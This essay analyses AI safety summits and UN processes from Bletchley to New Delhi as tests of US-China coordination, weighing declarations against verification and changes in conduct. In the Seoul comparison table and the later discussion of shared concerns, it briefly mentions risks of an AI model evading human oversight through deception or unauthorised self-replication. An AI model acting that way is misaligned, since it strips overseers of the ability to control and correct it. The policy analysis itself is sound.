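# AI safety summits and UN processes as tests of US-China coordination on AI

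## How a meeting can test coordination, and what China did at Bletchley and Seoul

The AI summits are a series of government meetings on artificial intelligence, held first at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 and then in Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). The early meetings dealt mainly with the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, have both taken part. They have also discussed AI at the United Nations and, since 2024, in direct talks.

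Observers draw opposite conclusions from these meetings. At the close of the Bletchley summit, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, pointed out that the United States and China had signed the same statement on the dangers of AI. Some people had told him not to invite China, and others had predicted that no agreement with it was possible. "Both were wrong," he said. Within a day, Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Henshall and Gordon (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, that anyone who saw the two countries coming together on AI at this summit was missing "the forest for the trees". Sunak and Drexel agreed on the facts but disagreed about how much a signature matters.

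### What a signature is worth

The summits mostly produce declarations, which are joint political statements without legal force. A treaty binds the states that consent to it, usually by ratification, and the other parties can hold them to its terms. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, has no ratification clause, entry-into-force date, dispute procedure or signature block. It ends with a list under the words "The countries represented were", so attending the summit was nearly the same as endorsing the declaration. A government that ignores such a statement breaks no law, though it may lose some credibility with the others.

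Coordination is more than this. It means that the two governments adjust what they do about AI in light of each other. Five questions help to tell whether a meeting produced any:

1. Were both governments present?
2. Did both endorse the same text?
3. Did the text require anything specific?
4. Could either government check what the other did?
5. Did either government change its conduct?

Attending a summit requires little of a government, and so does endorsing a general statement that no court or inspector enforces. A government that means to cooperate will do both, but so will one that only wants to look responsible or gain time for its own developers, so a signature does little to distinguish them. Verification is much more demanding. For the United States to verify what Chinese laboratories do, or the reverse, someone has to hand over test results or access to models that both governments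 treat as matters of national security. Changing conduct means giving up something the government wanted, or taking on something it would otherwise have skipped. A government that is bluffing has good reason to refuse both verification and changes in conduct. Agreeing to specific requirements is a stronger test than signing a general statement but a weaker one than these, because it requires no immediate sacrifice but makes a later breach visible.

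This test has limits. Two governments can coordinate without inspection when neither would gain by cheating, as ships' captains do when they agree on which side to pass. And a change in one government's conduct counts as coordination only if the other government influenced it, which is hard to establish because the United States and China each regulate AI for their own reasons.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

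Sunak's invitation to China caused trouble in the Conservative Party before the summit opened. In a letter quoted by The Independent, Liz Truss, the previous prime minister, told Sunak she was "deeply disturbed" by the invitation and asked him to withdraw it. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a tool of state control and that "no reasonable person" would expect it to keep to anything agreed at such a summit. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) was more hopeful, suggesting that the summit could help Britain assert itself in AI governance if it approached China delicately. Sunak argued in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. This did not really answer Truss's objection, which was about compliance. The summit could not settle whether China would comply either, because the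 agreed text required so little.

Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, spoke for the United States on the first day. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), she called the range of countries in the room inspiring. Vice President Kamala Harris gave a separate address at the US embassy in London that day, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and joined the summit the next day. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, who shared the opening stage with Raimondo. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent were also represented, according to *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

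Vice Minister Wu called for stronger management of technological risks, continued human control of AI, and a larger voice for developing countries. According to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, the delegation also promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles President Xi Jinping had announced two weeks earlier. Wu also said in the speech that all nations have the right to develop and use AI, which Drexel took as a reference to American restrictions on chip exports.

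Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the declaration that day. They said frontier AI could be dangerous because of deliberate misuse or unintended problems in keeping models aligned with what people intend. They expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepted that the models' most significant capabilities could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

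The commitments are much weaker than the diagnosis of the risks. The governments "resolve" to intensify their cooperation and to support a research network, and they "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in total. Each country is to build its own risk-based policies, and approaches may differ. The closest thing to a deadline is the hope of meeting again in 2024. No government has to test a model, report an accident or publish anything, so the United States and China could comply without taking any action.

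The summit did set one concrete joint task, a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), all the countries present welcomed the report, and Sunak announced that every country had committed to nominate experts for it. The promise was kept, and an interim version came out before the next summit, but the report does not restrain any country.

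China's part in the second day is harder to reconstruct. Under the UK government's programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak would convene a small group of governments, companies and experts while Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, met "international counterparts". The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) listed those due at Sunak's session on international priorities. The list included the United States, the European Union and the UN, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video, but not China. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had already said that some sessions were for "like-minded countries" and that it might not be appropriate for China to join them.

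Then the Chinese science ministry told Reuters, in *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023), that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day after all, although Wu appeared in neither the official handshakes nor the group photograph. According to a commentary in the South China Morning Post, Chinese officials were at Bletchley on both days but were not invited to the public meeting on safety and security risks. These accounts would be consistent if Wu attended Donelan's session and not Sunak's, but this is an inference, and a British spokesperson declined to discuss individual countries. Rank may also have been a factor, since Wu was junior to those in Sunak's session.

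The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement from Sunak's session at Bletchley, names ten countries, including the United States but not China, along with the European Union and a group of American and European AI companies. These governments planned to test frontier models developed in their own countries, before and after release, for dangers to national security and public safety. They also planned to share the results with other countries where a model would be deployed, when they could do so safely. The plan was heavily qualified, but it was the only part of Bletchley that came near to letting one government see what was happening in another's laboratories. Sunak also announced that Britain and the United States were each setting up an AI safety institute to do this work. Reuters reported that China did not back the testing agreement and that its ministry would not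 explain why. It remains unclear whether China turned the text down or never had the chance to join.

The most important American decision on China came before the summit, on 17 October 2023, when Raimondo's department tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Chinese foreign ministry accused Washington of violating the principles of competition and a market economy. Two weeks later Raimondo and Wu shared a stage, and the declaration did not address the controls.

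### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, a week after American and Chinese officials had held direct talks on AI in Geneva. The summit produced separate texts for leaders, ministers and companies, and China's involvement in each differed.

The leaders met by video on the first day. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists ten countries and the European Union as having adopted the leaders' text, the same ones that had joined the testing statement at Bletchley. China took no part. The leaders endorsed the code of conduct for AI developers that came out of the G7's Hiroshima process and pledged to promote "democratic values", a phrase that does not appear in the Bletchley Declaration. In an annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation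 on AI Safety Science* (2024), the same group said they aimed to create a network of institutes "among key partners".

The ministers' session on the second day was wider, and here China was in the room. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the closing press release, confirms that China attended in person, with representatives from government, academia and leading companies, and that it joined the ministers' discussion on AI safety. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed the resulting statement. China did not, and the press release gives no reason. The ministers' text does go further than Bletchley's:

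| | Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Seoul Ministerial Statement (May 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Countries behind it | 28 and the EU, including the US and China | 27 and the EU, including the US but not China |
| Misuse | Particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | Severe risk if a model could meaningfully help non-state actors obtain or use chemical or biological weapons |
| Loss of control | "Unintended issues of control" | Severe risk if a model could evade human oversight, for example by deception or by replicating without permission |
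| Thresholds | None; countries may classify risks in their own ways | A plan to identify the point at which risks become severe |
| Testing | Evaluation metrics and testing tools as part of national policy | A plan to share evaluation datasets and to collaborate on testing guidelines |
| Next step | Meet again in 2024 | Proposals on thresholds before the French summit of February 2025 |

The gain is mostly in precision. A government could later accuse another of crossing a threshold for severe risk, and there was now a deadline for proposing one. But the ministers only "recognize", "plan" and have an "ambition", so the statement that China declined to join would not have bound it to anything.

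This counts against the view that signing has no downside, since Beijing would then have had no reason to hold back. The Chinese government may have disliked the content, which included external evaluations and a central role for AI safety institutes, or it may have disliked the forum. A week after Bletchley, the Chinese ambassador in London published an article opposing the use of "exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI and supporting talks at the United Nations on an international institution (reproduced by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Chinese Ambassador to the UK Zheng Zeguang Publishes an Article*, 2023). By May 2024 the summit series had a leaders' tier that China could not enter, which somewhat resembled such a group. Brazil and Ireland are also on the Bletchley list but not on the ministers' list at Seoul, so China's absence may not have been a deliberate refusal,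 and the official texts do not establish the reason for it.

The Chinese company Zhipu.ai was one of sixteen firms that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the Seoul summit, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Each firm promised to publish a framework describing how it measures severe risks and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. If a firm could not keep a model below that level, it would "not develop or deploy" it at all. On paper, this is the most demanding commitment from either summit, and the only one that specifies when a party must stop. However, it is voluntary, and the parties are companies rather than governments.

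The list underrepresented China's leading AI companies, although the British government presented it as representing the world's most significant ones, including China's. Alibaba and Tencent had attended the Bletchley summit, but neither signed at Seoul. Zhipu, which did sign, ranked third in China among providers of language models to businesses. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the absence of other leading Chinese companies as a substantial limitation. The organisers had approached more Chinese firms, and Carnegie thought the poor response did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest. Chinese companies later made similar pledges of their own.

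Outsiders have had trouble checking any signatory's compliance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve developers' frameworks and found the commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54%, three times the current median. If independent researchers cannot tell whether a company has kept a published promise, a rival government has little chance of telling from the same document.

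The leaders' plan for a network went ahead in November 2024, when the US Departments of Commerce and State brought together safety institutes from nine countries and the European Commission in San Francisco for the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as TIME reported. China was not a member. In their statement of intent, the leaders had said that such partners might exchange information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor safety incidents and build joint evaluations. These are the practical ways governments could check on each other's frontier AI, and the United States was now developing them with its partners but without its main competitor.

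### A shared view of risk, and the reply

The case for Bletchley rests on what China was willing to say there. Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, called the results powerful and reported that China's leaders now repeatedly praise the summit. Singer also noted that, after the summit, Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for measures against loss of human control, and a 2024 Communist Party plan tied AI safety to national security and called for a body to regulate it. If both governments fear a terrorist with an engineered pathogen, or an AI system that deceives its developers, they have something to coordinate on despite their other disagreements.

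That much seems right and is worth having, but it is doubtful how much of it came from the summit. Xi's initiative of 18 October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley, already called on developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and on states to fight its misuse by terrorists. Wu could sign the declaration without changing China's position, because Beijing had just put the same main concerns in writing. This makes the agreement more credible as a statement of what China thinks, but weaker as evidence that China adjusted to anyone. Similarly, nothing shows that Bletchley, or anything Washington did, caused the later developments that Singer describes.

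Drexel replied more harshly that taking part in safety discussions might just give China time to work on its own AI. American diplomats, Drexel said, complain that whenever they try to deal separately with a common problem such as climate change or space debris, Beijing subordinates it to the wider contest with the United States. Drexel was just as critical of Washington, which in the same weeks had declared "something close to economic war" on China over AI.

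Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, argued that rivals do not need good relations to cooperate on a narrow interest. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 during the Cold War. The treaty shows that such cooperation is possible, but it created binding duties and required states without nuclear weapons to accept international inspection of their nuclear material. The declaration that China signed at Bletchley contained no binding duties or inspections, and the first steps towards mutual testing appeared in documents that China did not sign.

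## Three declarations: Paris, A Coruña and New Delhi

The United States signed the ministers' statement at Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In Paris in February 2025, China endorsed the summit's statement and the United States, three weeks into Donald Trump's second presidency, refused. A year later, neither government joined a declaration on military AI at A Coruña in Spain, but both endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration two weeks after that.

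### Paris, February 2025

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and most of the statement concerns access and development. The signatories were 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). They adopted six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without market concentration, good outcomes for workers, sustainability and international cooperation. They also announced projects such as an incubator for "public interest" AI and an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use.

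The statement barely addresses frontier risk. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments launched there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to "information integrity". The statement does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control, or propose the thresholds for severe risk that were planned at Seoul. In their firmest promise, the signatories reaffirmed their commitment to start two United Nations initiatives, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an international scientific panel.

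Washington declined to explain its refusal, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* mentioned reports that the Americans had raised concerns about the wording, said to include "sustainable and inclusive AI". The best evidence of the administration's thinking is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, *Remarks* (2025). Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He complained about the European Union's laws on online content and data protection, and said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. He also wanted AI to stay free of "ideological bias".

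Most of this was directed at Europe, but China came up too. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a free reasoning model the month before, and Nvidia's shares had dropped by 17%. According to DW, Vance warned that partnering with such cheap options meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He also accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance, and promised to block them, according to the transcript in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*.

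The United States probably refused to sign the Paris statement because it disliked the text's politics. The signatories endorsed gender equality, sustainability and a larger role for the UN, and warned against market concentration in an industry that American companies lead. Vance was clearly concerned about regulation, but the statement imposed none and placed no real burden on anyone. China's signature cannot have been enough to keep the United States away, because the same administration signed alongside China a year later. This explanation is an inference from Vance's speech and press reports, though the New Delhi text gives it some support.

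Britain also refused to sign, for nearly the opposite reason. Downing Street said that day that the declaration did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025) quoted a spokesman as saying, "This isn't about the US." Five months later a junior minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), gave the same explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, writing that the government had agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security.

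Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the British government disagreed with. But Britain signed a separate agreement on sustainability in Paris, which suggests that it did not share the reported American objection to that word. If both governments were sincere about their objections, a tougher passage on security might have persuaded Britain to sign the declaration, but not the United States.

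China gained a good deal from signing the statement and gave up almost nothing, since it only had to accept some unenforceable language on human rights. The statement favoured open AI models, and China was then promoting open-source AI as a way to spread the benefits worldwide, according to the Associated Press report in Dayton Daily News, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). The statement also backed talks at the UN, which the Chinese ambassador in London had asked for after Bletchley, and named the 2025 World AI Conference, which China hosts in Shanghai, among the next milestones. Chinese organisations also used the summit to launch the China AI Safety and Development Association, with what IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls "significant visibility".

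### A Coruña, February 2026

The meeting at A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026 was part of a different series, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands started in 2023. Harjani and Liu (2026) report in *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* that the United States and China both endorsed the "Call to Action" at The Hague in 2023, that the United States but not China endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" at Seoul in 2024, and that neither endorsed the 2026 text.

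Press accounts disagree on whether China signed the 2023 text in The Hague. The Reuters story in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), reports that China stayed out of both earlier texts. But Reuters's earlier report from The Hague, in South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, counted China among the signatories, as did DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*. The 2026 story is almost certainly wrong about 2023.

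The document that REAIM (2026) produced, "Pathways to Action", is not binding, but it is noticeably more practical than anything from Paris. It invites governments and others to:

- write testing and validation requirements into military doctrine and procurement;
- conduct legal reviews of weapons that use AI;
- keep audit trails, with a way to report incidents;
- share information on national policies and methods of legal review, "where consistent with national security";
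- explore visits to each other's facilities, where feasible;
- consider crisis-communication arrangements to avoid unintended escalation.

Information-sharing and visits would at least let one military see another's practices, although each government could choose what to show. Rivals need crisis communication more than allies do. Support from the two largest AI powers would have been useful, even though these measures were only suggestions.

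Of the 85 countries at the summit, 35 signed on the day. By late February, 40 had signed. *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) now lists 45 signatories, which still do not include the United States or China.

The reported reasons for the American refusal come from observers. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements. Horowitz and Kahn make a similar argument in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, and add that both the American and the Chinese delegations were substantially smaller than in 2024. Strained alliances help to explain why so many middle-sized countries hesitated, but they explain less about the United States, which caused the strain. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were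 uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, a reason that could apply to any military power.

Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates the Chinese foreign ministry's account of what its delegate, Li Chijiang, told the summit. Li said that weapon systems must always remain under human control and that China would not enter an AI arms race, and called for the UN to play its due role. None of this conflicts with the document China declined to sign, and the account gives no reason for the refusal.

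Jin Liang, a reporter for the Beijing Daily, offered explanations for both countries. In Jin's view, the United States wants to protect its lead and prefers to write rules with its allies, while China finds terms such as "responsible use" vague, suspects the framework of entrenching Western dominance, and needs room to catch up. Jin also thought that both governments saw little value in signing a text without binding force. These reasons partly conflict, since a text with no practical force would hardly hold back a country that is catching up. Beijing has not officially adopted Jin's explanations.

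Jin and the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, did agree that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be safer if all sides held back but nobody wants to be the only one who does. Jin attributed part of the problem to secrecy, which makes it extremely hard to verify what a rival's military is doing with AI.

China had earlier refused to endorse the Seoul blueprint, which called for human control over all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons (Fortune, 2024). That clause may have been an obstacle in 2024, but it was not the only one, since China also stayed out of the A Coruña text, which does not mention nuclear weapons.

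### New Delhi, February 2026

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi ran from 16 to 20 February. Its declaration, reproduced in Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has seven themes, and nearly all of them come with voluntary initiatives:

| Theme | What the endorsers "take note of" or "recognize" |
|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | A charter on spreading access to basic AI resources |
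| Economic growth and social good | A collection of successful AI uses for other countries to copy |
| Secure and trusted AI | A shared library of tools, benchmarks and best practices |
| Science | A network of institutions that use AI in research |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles on efficient AI and an infrastructure playbook |

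The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety". It comes closest when it says that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". No government has to fund, join or report on any of the initiatives. The companies had also softened their pledges since Seoul, where some had promised to hold back dangerous models. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in New Delhi they agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in neglected languages. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed dangers such as loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that these had not reached the official outcome.

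Reports differ on how many endorsed the declaration, partly because more countries joined later. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) gave 86 countries and two international organisations, matching the 88 "countries and international organisations" in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to the 91 that Vikaspedia, an Indian government portal, records. The embassy's list has 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund because it includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. The final total is therefore 89 countries and two organisations.

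The United States and China both signed the New Delhi declaration, but China hardly took part in the summit. Before it opened, NDTV expected a senior delegation under a vice minister of science and technology, the same rank that China had sent to Bletchley. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, described China as "all but absent". IAPS, an American think tank, was slightly less negative, describing a smaller delegation than in Paris and speeches that mostly repeated old positions. The summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year, which may fully explain China's limited participation, though Perrigo also noted that India and China are strategic adversaries.

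The American delegation was much more visible. Its head, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, told the other governments that "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He criticised the UN's Global Dialogue for its "general atmosphere of fear" and called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions". He also warned countries against joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic". The next day India released the declaration with the United States among its endorsers.

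Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the signature might show some openness to voluntary cooperation, even from an administration that rejects binding rules. It might, but the declaration contained very little for the administration to accept. Most of Kratsios's speech was a sales pitch for American technology, in which he called the United States "the only AI superpower willing and able" to give its partners real independence. On the sidelines, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains that Nolan describes as a way to counter Chinese AI efforts. The United States was therefore recruiting India against China in the same week that both powers endorsed the declaration.

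### Do weaker texts win both signatures?

A cynical reading is that the United States and China sign together only when a text asks nothing of them. Seven declarations from the two series bear on this:

| Declaration | US president | US | China | Most specific content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, military AI (February 2023) | Biden | Yes | Yes | General support for responsible use |
| Bletchley (November 2023) | Biden | Yes | Yes | Shared concerns and support for research |
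| Seoul, ministers (May 2024) | Biden | Yes | No | A plan to set thresholds for severe risk |
| Seoul, military AI (September 2024) | Biden | Yes | No | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| Paris (February 2025) | Trump | No | Yes | Starting a UN dialogue and scientific panel |
| A Coruña, military AI (February 2026) | Trump | No | No | Testing, legal reviews, audit trails, crisis communication |
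| New Delhi (February 2026) | Trump | Yes | Yes | Taking note of voluntary initiatives |

The three texts that both the United States and China signed are all very general, which is consistent with the reading that the two governments jointly sign only general texts. The New Delhi declaration fits this reading perfectly. The Paris statement counts against the related idea that a weak enough text will get both governments to sign, because it asked for very little and the United States still did not sign it.

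The change of president is the obvious rival explanation. Under Joe Biden the United States signed all four texts, including the two that China declined, and under Trump it signed one of three. It is hard to imagine Biden's officials refusing to sign in Paris over the word "inclusive". But the change of president cannot explain why Trump's officials refused in Paris and then signed in New Delhi, whereas differences between the texts might. The New Delhi declaration does not mention the UN, human rights or gender equality, and it adds respect for "national sovereignty" and praise for "industry-led voluntary measures". It reads much more like something the Trump administration could have written. The host may have mattered too, since Washington wanted India as a customer and ally. On this view, the United States, at least under Trump, signs only texts that are both undemanding and politically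 congenial.

China's choices correspond more closely to the strength of the text. Xi Jinping was in power throughout, and his government signed the four more general declarations and declined the three with more practical detail. But two of those three were about weapons, and the third came from a summit that had excluded China from its leaders' session.

The fairest comparison is between A Coruña and New Delhi, because the same two governments made both decisions within about two weeks. They refused the more specific A Coruña declaration and accepted the vaguer New Delhi one, as the cynical reading predicts. However, the first concerned their armed forces and the second economic development, so the subject may have mattered as much as the detail. Even the A Coruña text only invited governments to act. Neither summit series offered the two powers a text with firm obligations on both sides,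 so their signatures cannot show whether they would have accepted one.

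## Resolutions, the advisory report and new bodies at the United Nations

The United States and China both supported two United Nations resolutions on AI in 2024. The General Assembly adopted an American text in March and a Chinese one in July, before and after the Seoul summit in May, where China did not join the ministers' statement. Each of the Assembly's 193 member states has one vote, but its resolutions on subjects such as AI are non-binding recommendations. The United States accepted plans for two new UN bodies on AI under Joe Biden, but under Donald Trump it voted against appointing the members of one and sent a White House adviser rather than a minister to speak at the other.

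### Two resolutions in 2024

The United States proposed its resolution first. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, had worked since December to make China a co-sponsor, a state that puts its name to a draft before the Assembly adopts it. American diplomats took comments from 120 countries. At the request of developing countries, they added passages on threats to jobs and on the electricity and broadband that poor countries need before they can use AI. China signed on "at the last minute", according to Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024).

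The American text, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), became resolution 78/265 on 21 March. The Chinese text, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), became resolution 78/311 on 1 July. Both passed without a vote because no state asked for one, which doesn't show that every state supported every line. The UN General Assembly lists China as an additional sponsor of the American draft and the United States as an additional sponsor of the Chinese draft.

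| | Resolution 78/265 (March 2024) | Resolution 78/311 (July 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| First sponsors | 55 states, including the US | 28 states, including China |
| Main aim | Safe and trustworthy AI that serves the UN's development goals | Helping developing countries build their own AI capacity |
| Testing | Encourages testing and reducing risks before release | No request for testing |
| Incidents | Encourages users and third parties to report misuse and incidents | No request for reporting |
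| Human rights | Calls on states to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Calls for respect for human rights in general terms |
| Technology transfer | "On mutually agreed terms" | "On mutually agreed terms" |
| Business | An environment that enables innovation and entrepreneurship | A "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |

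Even the stronger safety passages in the American resolution only "encourage" states to act, in line with their own priorities. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law, concludes that the resolution sets goals and principles but creates no rules, treaty-drafting process or form of international governance.

China's wording on the business environment relates most directly to its dispute with the United States. Ten days before the Assembly adopted the Chinese text, the US Treasury announced a proposed rule to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told reporters that such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment and called on the United States to lift them, according to *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington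 supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (Lederer, 2024). China Daily mentioned Fu's complaint alongside the export controls on advanced chips that the United States has imposed since October 2022.

The resolution gives the Chinese reading some support. It calls for fair treatment across the "life cycle" of AI systems, which it defines to include sale and procurement. But this provision applies only to systems that are "safe, secure and trustworthy", and the resolution does not mention chips or provide a way to bring a complaint. The United States was therefore able to co-sponsor the text and keep its controls.

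Bloomberg called the Chinese resolution largely symbolic and the latest round in a "tug of war", whereas Lederer saw two rivals cooperating on the first international steps. The two resolutions had mostly different early backers, but their texts are compatible. Britain, Japan and most of the European Union were among the first to back the American draft, while Iran, Cuba and Venezuela were among the first to back the Chinese one. Only Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were on both original lists of sponsors. The Chinese text reaffirms the American one and repeats its opening pledge on digital divides word for word. Fu called the two resolutions complementary and thanked the United States for its "positive role" in the process.

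So the two governments adjusted to each other a little over drafting, but nothing suggests that they adjusted their policies. Fu had to combine his thanks with a protest about sanctions.

### The advisory body's report

While diplomats negotiated these texts, a group of experts was working on a more ambitious plan. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had convened this group, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, in October 2023. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They included Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan from China, and Alondra Nelson and Ian Bremmer from the United States.

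American companies had a larger presence than the members' nationalities suggest. The United Nations listed James Manyika of Google, one of the two co-chairs, under Zimbabwe, and Mira Murati, a member who was then chief technology officer of OpenAI, under Albania.

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, is best known for its finding that many countries are excluded from international AI initiatives. The body examined seven initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement. Only the seven G7 members had joined all of them, while 118 countries, including 48 of the 54 African states, had joined none.

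Brookings' *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, which discusses the draft, calls the case for a "governance deficit" thin and says it is natural that the countries with the most advanced AI took the lead. The choice of initiatives also exaggerates the contrast between the countries that joined all seven and the rest. One of the seven was a statement by G7 ministers, so no country outside the G7 was likely to have joined them all. The figure of 118 is harder to dismiss, because the list also included broad summits, and it helps to explain why developing countries might prefer the UN.

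The experts made seven recommendations:

1. An independent scientific panel to report every year on AI's capabilities and risks.
2. A policy dialogue, twice a year, in which governments would also share information about serious AI incidents voluntarily.
3. An exchange to compare technical standards and find gaps in them.
4. A network of centres to train officials and researchers and give them access to computing power.
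5. A global fund for countries that cannot afford the basics.
6. A framework for the data used to train AI.
7. A small AI office within the UN Secretariat to support the rest.

None of these would allow one country to inspect another's AI. The terms of reference had asked the group to consider a new international agency. Its members outlined one that could monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents and verify that states met their obligations, but they did not recommend creating it yet.

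Their reasons were that large institutions are hard to build and that they wanted to focus on near-term risks and on what the UN could do quickly. They also doubted that the obvious model, the International Atomic Energy Agency, would work well for AI. Nuclear technology depends on specific materials and on facilities that are expensive to build and hard to hide, while AI is a loose term for technology that companies and states develop for many purposes. They thought an agency might become necessary if developers were on course to build systems that nobody could control or trace, or if AI showed signs of "superintelligence". They conceded that a response might come too late if governments waited for the threat to appear.

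The report was a "majority consensus", and no member had to endorse every point, so the Chinese and American experts who took part did not commit their governments to it. Their work on it does show that people from both countries could work on the same plan, though the plan postponed the functions, such as verification, that would have tested their governments most.

### The scientific panel and the vote of 2026

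Two of the recommendations soon became UN bodies. In September 2024, heads of state adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus. In this set of commitments on digital technology, they promised to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The General Assembly established both with resolution 79/325, which Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington dates to 26 August 2025.

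The UN selected the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from more than 2,600 candidates. IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI* lists two nominees each from China and the United States. The members serve in a personal capacity until February 2029.

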